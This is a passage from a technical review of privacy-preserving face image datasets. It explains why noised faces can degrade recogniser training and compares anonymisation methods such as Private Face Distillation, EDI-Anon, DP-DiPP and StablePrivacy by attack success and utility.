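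Chen and colleagues also tested the recognisers on the standard benchmarks. Private Face Distillation scored highest on all of them, but often by very little. On LFW it reached 99.36%, against 99.35% for Metric-DP, a difference of less than one pair in 6,000. On CPLFW it reached 90.07%, against 89.60% for Metric-DP and 88.32% for DP-LoRA.

### Can anyone link the released pictures to real people?

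To test the privacy of the substitutes, Chen and colleagues gave an attacker the private photographs of all 150 people. The attacker looked for the private photograph most similar to each released picture in one attack, and for the most similar person in another. Chen and colleagues then repeated both attacks after using Arc2Face, a network that generates realistic faces from embeddings, to make the released pictures look more like photographs. Random guessing would pick the right person 0.67% of the time.

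Attacks on Private Face Distillation succeeded 0.70% of the time on average, and those on the differentially private method in the comparison succeeded 0.96% of the time, both close to guessing. When Chen and colleagues left out only the rotation, the photograph most similar to a distilled picture was of the right person for 46% of the pictures in the age test and for more than 96% in the other three tests. With the rotation, this fell below 1% in every test.

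The rotation did not make the pictures clearly worse for training. It raised the score by 2.2 points for age differences and 1.5 points for surveillance, and lowered it by 0.1 points for turned faces and 0.2 points for infrared. This is the best evidence in the study that a publisher can hide people's identities and still keep much of what a recogniser learns from the pictures.

An attribute classifier did no better than chance at inferring a person's race, gender and age group from the substitutes. This test is less informative because the classifier was trained on ordinary faces, so it might fail on abstract pictures even if they contain that information.

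Private Face Distillation has no formal guarantee, so the evidence for its privacy is only as good as the attacks it was tested against. The reported attacks compare each released picture directly with the private photographs. The rotation is designed to defeat that comparison while leaving the similarities between people unchanged. An attacker with photographs of the 150 people could therefore compute the similarity of all 11,175 pairs and do the same for the 150 released classes. They could then look for the assignment of names to classes that makes the two lists agree. If Anna looks unusually like Ben and unusually unlike everyone else, her class should be unusually similar to Ben's and unusually different from the rest.

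The attacker would not need to know the rotation. The attack's success would depend on how accurately the attacker could measure the similarities from the abstract pictures, and on whether the 150 people include enough distinctive patterns. It would be easier for an attacker who already knew who some of the classes were. In their work on matching faces across recognisers, Rubab and colleagues show that a rotation estimated from known pairs of embeddings can then be applied to other people. The more faithfully the released pictures preserve the relations that help a recogniser learn, the more information they would give such an attacker.

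## Why can more noisy training data lower recognition accuracy?

Adding faces protected with noise to public photographs has sometimes produced a worse recogniser than the public photographs alone, even though a heavily noised face still contains a little information. Noised images can make the model's estimates less precise, lead it to learn the wrong relationships, act like images with wrong labels, or use up training time. Enough extra noised images can make up for the loss of precision but do not fix the other problems.

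### Averaging clean and noised photographs

Recognisers usually learn one reference embedding, called the class centre, for each person in the training set. Training moves the embeddings of that person's photographs towards it. The simplest model of this process is an average. Suppose a developer has n clean photographs of Anna and wants to estimate one number that describes her face, such as the usual brightness of one block. If that number varies between photographs with variance σ², the average of the n photographs has variance σ²/n.

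The developer now adds r noised photographs for every clean one. The noise has variance τ², so each noised value has variance σ² + τ². If all (1 + r)n values get equal weight, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+rn(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}{(1+r)^2n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r+r\tau^2/\sigma^2}{(1+r)^2}$$

The noised photographs do harm when the last fraction is greater than 1, which means

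$$1+r+\frac{r\tau^2}{\sigma^2}>(1+r)^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r<\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}-1$$

For example, suppose the brightness of the block varies with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels, and the publisher uses DP-Pix with Fan's defaults, which add noise with a standard deviation of 45. Then τ² = 9σ², and adding fewer than eight noised photographs for every clean one makes the average less accurate. The table gives the variance of the average, divided by the variance with the clean photographs alone.

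| Noised photographs per clean one (r) | Equal weights | Weights that allow for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With one noised photograph per clean one, the developer has twice as many photographs, but their average has 2.75 times the variance of the average of the clean photographs alone. With ten per clean one, the variance is lower than with the clean photographs alone. More data can therefore solve this problem, but the amount needed grows quickly with the noise. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is 225 before clipping, and the developer would need more than 224 noised photographs per clean one to benefit. These have to be different photographs, because averaging many noised copies of the same one reduces the noise but adds no information about how Anna looks on other days.

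The last column shows that the harm comes from the equal weights. Inverse-variance weighting gives each value a weight of one divided by its variance, so in this example a noised photograph counts a tenth as much as a clean one. The variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}$$

This is never larger than σ²/n, so noised photographs can no longer do harm.

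Ordinary training gives every image equal weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) models language-model training on mixed data in a similar way, using an effective noise variance equal to the average of the variances of the good and bad data, weighted by their shares. A developer who knows the publisher's settings could give noised faces less weight, but no single weight suits every feature. If another feature varied with a standard deviation of 45, a noised photograph would be worth half a clean one for that feature and a tenth of one for Anna's block.

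### How many noised images does local privacy require?

The averaging example uses one kind of noise, and a better mechanism might lose less information. In *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013), Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved a limit that applies to every mechanism. When ε is below 1, local differential privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to at most ε²n. This holds for any statistical problem whose best possible error rate can be found with classical information-theoretic methods. At ε = 0.5, a researcher can learn no more from 1,000 protected records than from about 250 unprotected ones.

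The penalty is larger when the researcher wants to estimate many numbers at once. For many problems with d numbers, the effective sample size falls to about

$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{d}$$

For the 42 block averages of an AT&T portrait at ε = 0.5, n noisy photographs are worth about n/168 clean ones. A collection the size of CASIA-WebFace, with 494,414 photographs, would then be worth about 2,900 clean ones. These figures leave out constant factors, so they give only the rough size of the penalty.

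Laplace noise on a whole face can take far more photographs to offset. At a scale of 20,528, which 16 × 16 blocks require for a whole-face ε of 0.5, it would take about 3.7 million noised photographs to estimate Anna's block as accurately as one clean photograph, even if the publisher left out the clipping. More data could offset this noise in theory, but no face dataset is large enough.

DP-Pix with Fan's default settings avoids this limit only because its privacy guarantee is much weaker. Its ε for two different faces is 322, far outside the range where Duchi and colleagues' ε² formula applies.

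### Clipping shifts the average

In the averaging example the errors cancel, but clipping makes dark blocks too light on average and light blocks too dark. If a block has the true value v and the Laplace noise has scale λ, the average value after clipping to the range 0–255 is

$$v+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(e^{-v/\lambda}-e^{-(255-v)/\lambda}\right)$$

At ε = 0.1 with Fan's other defaults, the noise scale λ is 159. On average, a dark block with a true value of 40 comes out at 81, and a block with a true value of 100 comes out at 112. The contrast between them shrinks from 60 grey levels to 31, and averaging more noised photographs does not restore it.

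This bias can outweigh any gain in precision. The average of ten clean photographs of Anna's dark block has a mean squared error of 22.5. If the developer adds ten noised photographs with equal weight, the average is about 21 grey levels too high, and the squared bias alone is 427, nineteen times the clean average's total error. Adding a hundred more noised photographs moves the average even closer to 81.

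A developer who knows λ can undo most of the shift by calculating which true value would produce the observed average. The publisher could also release the values without clipping, although ordinary image files cannot store numbers below 0 or above 255. Both remedies work on averages, and the usual way of training a network on the pictures doesn't include either of them.

### Noise shrinks what a model learns from a feature

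Noise also causes a bias without any clipping. Suppose a quantity y depends on a feature x of the face, with a slope of β, and x has a standard deviation of s. The developer sees only z = x + u, where u is independent noise with variance ω². If the developer fits a straight line to a very large number of noised images by least squares, the slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(z,y)}{\text{Var}(z)}=\beta\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+\omega^2}$$

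The noise is unrelated to y, so it leaves the numerator unchanged and enlarges the denominator. For a feature with a standard deviation of 30 and Laplace noise with a scale of 32, the noise variance ω² is 2 × 32² = 2,048. The fitted slope is then 30²/(30² + 2,048) = 900/2,948 of the true slope, or about 0.31 times as steep. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so adding more of the same data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the slope.

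Whether the slope is wrong depends on the images the model is later used on. The table gives the mean squared error each slope adds to the predictions when β = 1.

| Slope | Used on clean images | Used on noised images |
|---|---|---|
| 1, learned from clean images | 0 | 2,048 |
| 0.31, learned from noised images | 434 | 625 |

When the training and test images have the same noise, the shrunken slope is the right one. Much of the variation in a noised feature is noise, so a model should give the feature less weight. On clean images, that lower weight makes the model miss real differences. This helps explain how a recogniser can do well on noised faces even though training on noised images makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs.

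A line fitted to a mixture of clean and noised images has a slope between those fitted to each kind alone. With equal numbers of each, the slope is 0.47 times the true one. A straight line has to use the same slope for every image, but a neural network may do better because it can learn to detect noisy images and process them differently.

Noise shrinks weak features more than strong ones. The same Laplace noise shrinks a feature with a standard deviation of 60 by a factor of 0.64 and one with a standard deviation of 10 by a factor of 0.05. A model trained on noised faces therefore relies too much on whatever varies most in the pictures, which may be the lighting or the hair, and gives almost no weight to the small differences around the eyes that distinguish two similar people. Shrinking every feature by the same factor would hardly affect a face recogniser, since cosine similarity ignores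 the length of an embedding.

### When the label no longer matches the picture

With enough noise, a picture of Anna no longer shows who she is, but it keeps her label, so the network is still trained to recognise her in it. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) describes the effect of such unidentifiable images, though the ones it discusses are mostly blurred or low-resolution. The network learns to rely on something else that goes with the label, such as the colour of the clothes or the resolution of the picture. These shortcuts lower the training error but are useless for recognising people.

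Unidentifiable images can also have too much influence on training. In the standard loss for training a recogniser, an image's learning signal is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the right person. Late in training, P might be 0.99 for a clear photograph. It is close to zero for an unidentifiable one, because the image doesn't distinguish the right person from thousands of others, so the signal is about 100 times as strong. If a tenth of the images were unidentifiable, they would produce about 92% of the total signal.

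ArcFace reduces this imbalance somewhat by multiplying the signal by a factor that depends on the angle between an image's embedding and its class centre. With the usual settings, the factor is about 1.7 at 30° and 0.9 at 90°, the likely angle for an unidentifiable image. The unidentifiable tenth of the images would still produce about 85% of the signal.

AdaFace, a method proposed by Kim and colleagues, is designed to ignore such images. It roughly estimates an image's quality from the length of its embedding before the embedding is scaled to length one. This length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard quality score. AdaFace emphasises the images that the network gets wrong when quality appears high, and the easier images when quality appears low, because a difficult low-quality image probably shows nothing useful. Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four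 benchmarks with many low-quality faces. The distortions they added were cropping, blur and changes in light and colour, so it is unclear whether the length of an embedding would also reveal Laplace noise.

The difference between noisy images and wrong labels matters for how much data can help. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a paper on training data for language models, gives a formula for each. With additive noise, the effective number of examples falls in proportion to the noise variance, but never to zero. With two classes and a share η of randomly wrong labels, D examples are worth only

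$$D_{\text{eff}}=D(1-2\eta)^2$$

Suppose a developer has 700 clear photographs of two people and 300 in which noise has destroyed the identity. The labels on the destroyed pictures are no better than coin tosses, which is equivalent to 150 wrong labels, so η is 0.15. The 1,000 pictures are then worth 490 clear ones, and the developer would do better to delete the 300. Adding more destroyed pictures steadily lowers the collection's value. With 7,000 of them, it is worth about 64 clear photographs.

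This calculation is pessimistic for noised faces because the formula assumes that bad examples look like good ones, as when a clear photograph of Ben is labelled Anna. A network can distinguish noise from a clear face and may learn to keep the noise from affecting how it processes clear faces. Unlike a photograph of Ben, a destroyed picture also doesn't pull Anna's class centre towards any particular person.

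Researchers on face datasets also distinguish these cases. A label flip is a photograph of one person in the dataset under another's name, and an outlier is a picture of someone or something outside the dataset. A destroyed face is closer to an outlier. In 2018, the researchers who built the IMDb-Face dataset examined both kinds of error in two large web collections. They found that a recogniser needed a few orders of magnitude more images from the original collections to match the accuracy it reached with a cleaned subset. The extra images compensated for the errors in that case because many of them were correctly labelled.

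### Training time and memory

A network can also lower its training error by memorising the random pattern in each noised picture together with its label. This uses some of the network's capacity but doesn't help it recognise new photographs, which will have different noise or none. A larger collection is harder to memorise, which pushes the network towards patterns that many images share, but training on it also takes longer.

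If the number of training steps is fixed, adding noised images means the network sees each clean one less often. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, trained recognisers for 250,000 steps with 512 images in each step, so the network saw each of their 5.18 million photographs about 25 times. If a developer added ten noised faces for every clean one, the network would see each clean face only about twice in the same number of steps. Adding more noised images would reduce this further, but longer training can solve the problem.

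### When a little noise helps

Noise can also improve a model, and developers sometimes add it to their training images on purpose. For a straight line with slope w, averaging the squared error over noise with variance ω² gives

$$\mathbb E\left[(y-w(x+u))^2\right]=(y-wx)^2+\omega^2w^2$$

The first term on the right is the error on the clean image. The second penalises large slopes, so training with noise favours models that respond less strongly to small changes in the image. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that something similar holds for neural networks when the noise is small. Such penalties are a form of regularisation, which makes a model less likely to fit accidental details of its training data.

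The shrunken slope from before is therefore useful when the developer has so few images that the fitted slope would be unreliable anyway. If v is the variance in y that the feature does not explain, the best amount of noise is approximately

$$\omega^2=\frac{v}{n\beta^2}$$

If β = 1 and the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 60, the best noise has a standard deviation of about 19 grey levels for ten images and 1.9 for a thousand. The best amount of noise falls as the dataset grows, but the noise that a publisher adds for privacy does not.

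A developer who adds noise to clean photographs also has more control over it. The program can generate new noise each time a photograph is used in training, so the network has no fixed pattern to memorise, and the developer can reduce the noise if the results get worse. The noise in a published face image is the same every time, and the developer cannot remove it.

### Do better images matter more than additional ones?

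In October 2026, Dias and colleagues published their experiment on MS1MV3, a widely used training set with 93,431 identities that others had already cleaned. They looked for defects in it and trained ArcFace recognisers after correcting different ones. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks over two training runs. The last column shows how much sooner the recogniser reached the best accuracy achieved with the original dataset.

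| Change to the training set | Images removed | Accuracy | Training steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.20% | |
| Near-duplicates removed | 15.4% | 97.27% | 23.7% |
| Same number removed at random | 15.4% | 97.18% | Not reached in both runs |
| Labels merged where one person had several | 0% | 97.23% | 21.8% |
| Cartoons, statues and other non-photographs removed | 1.0% | 97.23% | 21.8% |
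| Same, plus bad crops and pictures with several faces | 1.75% | 97.19% | Not reached in both runs |

Removing 800,000 photographs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. The recogniser had more than five million photographs, and adding more would apparently have improved its precision very little. Noised faces would improve it even less, but any bias they introduced would remain.

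The cartoons and statues are the closest match to faces that noise has destroyed, because they carry a real person's label but are not photographs of that person. Removing them cut the training steps by about a fifth, although they made up only 1% of the images, which fits the idea that a few unsuitable images can waste a lot of training. But accuracy changes very slowly near the end of training, so a small difference between two runs can look like a large reduction in steps. The 0.03-point gain in accuracy is also within the variation between runs.

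Dias and colleagues deliberately kept photographs with severe blur or partly covered faces. Their results show that the effect of a bad image depends on what is wrong with it. Because they did not add noise to any faces, the results do not show how harmful Laplace noise would be.

### Mixing clean and noised images in image generators

The most detailed experiments on the share of noised images concern diffusion models, which generate images. In *How much is a noisy image worth?*, Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) trained more than 80 of these models, varying the amount of Gaussian noise and the share of training images that contained it. They measured the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID is better. The table shows the results at their strongest standard setting, noise with a standard deviation of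 0.2. This is about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual in such models.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ (30,000 faces) | ImageNet (1.3 million pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 10% clean, the rest left out | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean, 90% noised | 2.75 | 1.68 |
| All noised, best method | 12.97 | 5.32 |

Adding the noised images to the clean tenth recovered nearly all of the quality. The last row also shows the effect of quantity. On the small face dataset, 30,000 noised images were slightly less useful than 3,000 clean ones, but on ImageNet, 1.3 million noised images were clearly more useful than 130,000 clean ones.

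These good results depend on a training method that takes the noise into account. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength. The clean images teach it all strengths, and the noised images teach it only strengths greater than the noise they already contain. For those, the program adds more noise to a published image Xₙ to get Xₜ, and it has to estimate the clean image X₀, which it never sees. Because the program knows both noise variances, it can use the relation

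$$\mathbb E[X_0\mid X_t]=X_t+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2-\sigma_n^2}\Big(\mathbb E[X_n\mid X_t]-X_t\Big)$$

If the total noise variance σₜ² is twice the noise variance σₙ² in the published image, the factor is 2. The network can learn the average step from the noisier image to the published one, and doubling that step gives an estimate of the clean image. This corrects the bias from treating the published image as clean.

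Daras and colleagues estimate from comparisons between their models that 1.5 to 1.75 noised images could replace one clean image at this setting, as long as at least a tenth of the images were clean. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the FID fell from 11.93 with no clean images to 3.53 with only 1% clean images.

Noised images that lose little of their value for training a generator may lose much more for training a recogniser. Noise destroys fine detail first, and Daras and colleagues point out that FID penalises errors in fine texture less than errors in structure. A recogniser may need that detail to tell two similar people apart. Their theory shows how much the loss of value can depend on the task. It considers images from k unknown groups, where "clean" images have a noise level of 1. An image with a noise level of 2 is worth 1/16 of a clean one for finding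 the broad structure of the data, but only 1/2^(4k−2) for locating the groups precisely, which is 1/1,024 for three groups. Face datasets have labels that identify which pictures belong together, so a recogniser should avoid much of this penalty.

### The same images can help or harm

In a follow-up, *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training treats good and bad images alike. They blurred 90% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained diffusion models on the result. The experiment used blur instead of noise, but it directly compares adding degraded images with leaving them out. Training on only the clean 10% gave an FID of 8.79.

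When the training treated all images alike, adding images with the mildest blur helped a great deal, giving an FID of 2.47 (lower is better). With stronger blur, the FID rose to 11.42, then 28.26 and finally 45.32. At the strongest setting, adding nine blurred images for every clean one made the FID about five times higher than with the clean images alone.

The new method benefited from the same strongly blurred images, achieving an FID of 6.16. It first trains a classifier to distinguish clean pictures from blurred ones after adding noise to both. It then uses the blurred pictures only at or above the noise level where the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. The harm therefore came from how training used the blurred images, since they still contained useful information.

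The theory behind the method has the same two parts as the example with Anna's dark block. Additional images reduce random error, while degraded images add a bias that depends on their share of the training set:

$$\text{bias}\ \propto\ \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here n₁ is the number of clean images and n₂ is the number of degraded ones. As n₂ grows, the random error approaches zero, but the bias approaches a fixed limit above zero. The theory also explains why the degraded images are useful only at high noise levels, where clean and degraded images differ less.

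Daras and colleagues mention faces blurred for privacy as future work, because only part of the picture is degraded. Their method has no obvious equivalent for a recogniser, because a recogniser does not learn separately at each noise level. A developer therefore cannot simply assign noised faces to the levels where they do no harm.

### The missing experiment on faces

No published experiment appears to add increasing numbers of Laplace-noised faces to a clean training set and test the recogniser on clean photographs. *Lossy Compression of Noisy Data for Private and Data-Efficient Learning* (2022) partly matches this design. It trains separate classifiers on clean and noised CelebA faces and tests each on both kinds of image, but part of the experiment uses Gaussian noise, and the classifiers predict gender instead of identity.

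Hanisch and colleagues trained ArcFace on sets with different shares of anonymised faces, including faces anonymised with DP-Pix, and tested the recognisers on anonymised faces. They kept the number of training images the same, so each anonymised face replaced a clean one. For most anonymisation methods, training sets with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% anonymised faces gave similar results. They reported a tipping point for Snow but not for DP-Pix.

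The test on recordings of how people walk showed the clearest decline. At two of the three noise levels, the recogniser was most accurate when 25% of its training data was noised, and it became less accurate with each increase in that share, to 50%, 75% and 100%. With no noised training data, it did no better than guessing. The recogniser therefore needed some noisy examples to adapt, but beyond that, clean examples were more useful.

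The loss of precision is a more likely cause of this decline than shrunken slopes. Each noisy recording that replaced a clean one made it harder to learn how people's walks differ, and with only 57 people and 20 recordings of each, there was too little data to average out the noise. Shrunken slopes cannot explain the decline because the test recordings were noisy too, and training entirely on noisy data should therefore have produced the most suitable slopes.

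## Can other methods give more privacy for the same loss of utility?

Some alternatives to uniform noise, which has the same scale everywhere in an image, keep more utility at the same measured risk, but those with the clearest gains have no formal guarantee. Researchers measured the privacy of targeted noise, noise on shared reference data, and generated replacement faces by how often an attack succeeded. They measured the privacy of private compression and differentially private generators by ε, so the two groups cannot be ranked on one scale. An attack's success rate shows only how well one attacker did, and a better attacker may do much better, whereas ε limits every attacker but can be so large that the limit is useless.

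### Adding noise only to the pixels that reveal identity

Recognisers rely on some parts of a face more than others, so uniform noise damages many pixels that hardly help an attacker. Haffar, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Incremental Image Anonymization*, propose altering only the most revealing pixels, and only as much as necessary. Their method, EDI-Anon, works in rounds:

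1. Train a recogniser on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph that it still identifies, compute how strongly a small change in each pixel would push it towards the person it considers second most likely.
3. Alter the 10% of pixels with the strongest effect, using a mild setting of blur, pixelisation or DP-Pix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recogniser identifies no more than a chosen share of the photographs, such as 1%.

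Haffar and colleagues tested this on 5,246 large photographs of 240 people. They measured utility with classifiers for age, gender and race, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls with both misses and false alarms. At equal identification rates, the targeted versions of pixelisation, DP-Pix and DP-Blur had more than twice the average score of the uniform versions. Ordinary blur and masks over the eyes and mouth had left more people identifiable, and targeting made little difference for these methods.

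Adding random noise to pixelised images did not give a better score for the same privacy. With about 16% of the photographs still identifiable, the average score was 79.2% for targeted DP-Pix, which adds this noise, compared with 82.5% for targeted pixelisation and 83.8% for targeted blur. DeepPrivacy2, which replaces people with generated ones, scored 73.9% at the same identification rate.

The test probably exaggerates the loss of utility from uniform noise, because the classifiers had learned only from clean photographs. With DP-Pix at ε below 1, they did little better than guessing. But these photographs measure 1024 × 1024 pixels, so each would contain 4,096 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, compared with 42 for an AT&T portrait. At ε = 0.5 and m = 16, the noise averaged over 1/42 of the picture would have a standard deviation of less than 5 grey levels, compared with 45 for the portrait. A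 classifier trained on such pictures could learn to average out much of the noise, and so could an attacker, but Haffar and colleagues did not train any model on the anonymised pictures.

Haffar and colleagues measured privacy by attacking the altered images with the same recogniser that had chosen which pixels to alter. This makes targeted noise similar to an adversarial perturbation, which can fool one recogniser and fail against another. They describe the attack as a worst case because the recogniser had been trained on the original of every photograph. However, it had not been trained on altered photographs, and they leave attacks that reconstruct the face to future work.

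An attacker who had the originals could find the match without a recogniser, by comparing pixels. The DP-Pix version reached the 1% target in seven rounds, each altering 10% of the pixels, so at least 30% of the pixels in every picture were unchanged. Because these pixels are unchanged, there is no finite ε for two different faces. LDP-Slicing and DCTDP also spread their noise unevenly, but they fix how it is divided before they process the photograph, so the division reveals nothing about the person in it.

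Haffar and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the DP-Pix version. They point out that m = 16 covers only 0.0015% of the pixels in their photographs. When they set m to cover the whole image, the output was random at every ε they tried.

### Adding noise while compressing the image

Noised pictures take up a lot of storage space because random noise hardly compresses. A pixel with a completely random colour still takes up 24 bits, even though it contains no information about the original. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (Flamich, Güner and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-DiPP, a method that adds the noise and compresses the picture in a single process.

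In DP-DiPP, the sender steers a diffusion model towards the private image. At each diffusion step, the sender and the recipient generate the same list of random candidates from a shared seed, and the sender transmits only the position of one candidate in the list. The recipient looks up that candidate and continues from there.

The sender chooses partly at random, favouring candidates that suit the private image. Without that randomness, the transmitted position would have no privacy guarantee. If the noise in one step satisfies ε-differential privacy, the transmitted position satisfies it with a budget of 2αε, where α controls how strongly the sender favours suitable candidates. Flamich and colleagues use α = 2, so compression makes the budget four times as large. They also replace the diffusion model's usual Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, because Gaussian noise can satisfy differential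 privacy only with an allowance δ. Together, the random choice and the Laplace noise roughly doubled the file size but hardly changed a classifier's accuracy.

The classifier was trained on 5,000 privatised CIFAR-10 images and no clean ones. DP-DiPP needed only 3–11% as many bits as adding Laplace noise and saving the result as a PNG, for similar accuracy at a similar ε. It therefore saves a lot of storage but does not offer more privacy for the same loss of accuracy.

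The guarantee is also weak for a whole picture. Flamich and colleagues measured privacy by ε per pixel, with values from 1 to 256. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the strictest setting gives a total ε of 1,024 for two different pictures. The diffusion model was trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures that were not part of the test. Anyone publishing face images would need a similar collection of public photographs. Nobody appears to have tested DP-DiPP on faces.

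### Putting the noise on shared reference data

Sometimes several organisations want to train a model together without showing one another their photographs. For such cases, *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not add its noise to the private data.

Each organisation reduces every photograph to 400 numbers, using patterns from a public collection. It then applies its own secret rotation and shift to those numbers and uploads the result to an analyst, who trains the model. As in Private Face Distillation, a rotation does not change the distances between faces. But every organisation uses a different rotation, so the analyst cannot combine the uploads directly.

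To make their transformed photographs comparable, the organisations share a table of random reference records, called anchors, which the analyst does not receive. Each organisation transforms its copy of the table in the same way as its photographs and uploads the result. The analyst can then work out which rotations align the transformed tables and apply the same rotations to the transformed photographs.

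This protection fails if one organisation secretly gives the analyst the original table. The analyst then has the reference records before and after each rotation, and can calculate the rotation and undo it exactly. Adding noise to the uploaded faces limits what the analyst recovers, but it also damages every record the model learns from. Nosaka and colleagues add the noise to the reference records instead. For organisation i, the two uploads are

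$$Y_i=X_iO_i+s_i,\qquad B_i=AO_i+s_i+vW_i$$

Here Xᵢ is the private data, A is the reference table, Oᵢ is the rotation and sᵢ is the shift applied to every row. Wᵢ is Gaussian noise, and v sets its strength. The analyst can now only estimate the rotation, so any reconstructed faces contain errors. The alignment between organisations also becomes less exact, but the distances within each organisation's data do not change.

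Nosaka and colleagues tested this with ten organisations, each holding photographs of 100 people, and trained a model to detect smiles. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on smiling and non-smiling faces. Guessing would give 50%. The attacker reconstructed a photograph and tried to pick out another photograph of the same person from a line-up of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

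| Attacker picks the right person | CelebA, noise on private data | CelebA, noise on reference data | VGGFace2, noise on private data | VGGFace2, noise on reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 63.75% | 71.15% | 68.62% | 73.65% |
| 15–25% | 70.56% | 79.22% | 76.28% | 78.14% |
| 45% or more | 83.52% | 83.82% | 80.54% | 80.10% |

Moving the noise to the reference data helped most when the attack was least successful, and made almost no difference when the attacker could identify nearly half the people or more.

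The gain over not aligning the uploads is smaller. A model trained on the unaligned uploads reached 69.06% on CelebA and 72.90% on VGGFace2, so at the lowest risk the noisy reference records added only 2.1 and 0.75 percentage points. On VGGFace2, sharing faces with noise on the private data was worse than not sharing. The shared model reached 68.62% at the lowest risk, compared with 71.89% for separate models for each organisation.

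Alignment helped more when there were more organisations. With 50 organisations, the model trained on unaligned data fell to 61.18% on CelebA, while the model with noisy reference data reached 70.31% at the lowest risk.

All these privacy figures come from an attack with an ordinary recogniser. Nosaka and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what an attacker could learn, and state that noise on the reference data does not provide differential privacy for individual records. Someone who already had about 400 of an organisation's photographs, and knew which uploaded record belonged to each, could probably calculate the rotation exactly without the reference table, because the uploaded faces contain no noise. The analyst also receives only lists of numbers and labels such as "smiling", so the method does not produce pictures that a publisher could release for other purposes.

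### Replacing the face with a generated one

A publisher can avoid visible noise by replacing each face with a generated one. *StablePrivacy* (Leibl and Mayer, 2024) does this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generator receives a very noisy version of the original face, which preserves its rough structure, and a picture of an artificial person whose features it should use. The program selects this person from a library of 1,000 generated faces, excluding any that a face recogniser scores as too similar to the original.

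Privacy was measured by altering one photograph in each same-person pair in Labeled Faces in the Wild and testing whether ordinary recognisers still accepted the pair. The table gives the true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the altered pictures with real ones, much as FID does. Lower is better in every column.

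| Method | Accepted by FaceNet | Accepted by ArcFace | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.60% | 96.13% | |
| Pixelisation, 16 × 16 | 0.56% | 0.33% | 0.0417 |
| CIAGAN | 3.40% | 5.83% | 0.0105 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 11.64% | 8.60% | 0.0004 |
| StablePrivacy | 0.87% | 1.03% | 0.0017 |

StablePrivacy protected people almost as well as pixelisation against this attack, and its pictures looked far more like real photographs. But neither recogniser had been trained on altered faces. McPherson and colleagues' network was trained on altered faces and identified 57.6% of pixelised celebrity photographs, so the low rates for pixelisation here do not prove that it hides people well. StablePrivacy might also do worse against a recogniser trained on images it had altered.

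One of Leibl and Mayer's experiments also shows how much identifying information can remain in a noised face. When they left out the artificial person, the generator tended to rebuild the original face from the noisy version, and FaceNet accepted 24.3% of the pairs. When they kept the artificial person but started from pure noise instead of the noisy original, the rate fell to 0.60%, but the images looked less realistic (KID 0.0028).

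Generated faces are usually better for training than blurred or pixelised ones. Leibl and Mayer trained face detectors on several anonymised versions of WIDER FACE, and the version from StablePrivacy gave the best results. Klomp and colleagues had found a similar advantage for DeepPrivacy over blur and pixelisation. Chen and colleagues' paper on image retrieval describes earlier tests on street scenes and everyday snapshots in which generated replacements consistently beat traditional methods. A detector can learn to find conspicuous blurred or pixelised patches instead of faces, and realistic replacements avoid this problem. However, StablePrivacy made some faces unrealistic, especially small, partly covered or sharply turned ones.

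Training a face recogniser also requires all of a person's pictures to show the same face. StablePrivacy chooses the artificial person separately for each photograph, so two pictures of Anna can show two different people under the same label. A publisher could give each real person a fixed replacement, but the library has only 1,000 faces and CASIA-WebFace has 10,575 people, so some people would have to share a face.

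Many methods meant to hide identity do not hide it from current recognisers. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei and colleagues compared 12 methods on 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people and combined privacy, image quality and several kinds of utility into a score called HiFD. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component makes the whole score low. Adv-Makeup, which draws artificial make-up around the eyes, would have had the highest ordinary average, but its HiFD score was only 0.056 out of 1 because it hid almost nobody's identity.

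Wei and colleagues counted a face as hidden if a group of three recognisers no longer matched it to its original at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Only three methods hid more than 27% of the faces:

| Method | Type | Faces hidden | Expression recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN | Generated face | 95.9% | 37.0% |
| TI-DIM | Adversarial perturbation | 93.5% | 62.5% |
| TIP-IM | Adversarial perturbation | 93.0% | 61.3% |

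CIAGAN hid identity, but the expression classifier was much less accurate on its images than on the original photographs, where it was right 77.8% of the time. The two adversarial methods kept more of the expression, but people can still easily recognise the faces.

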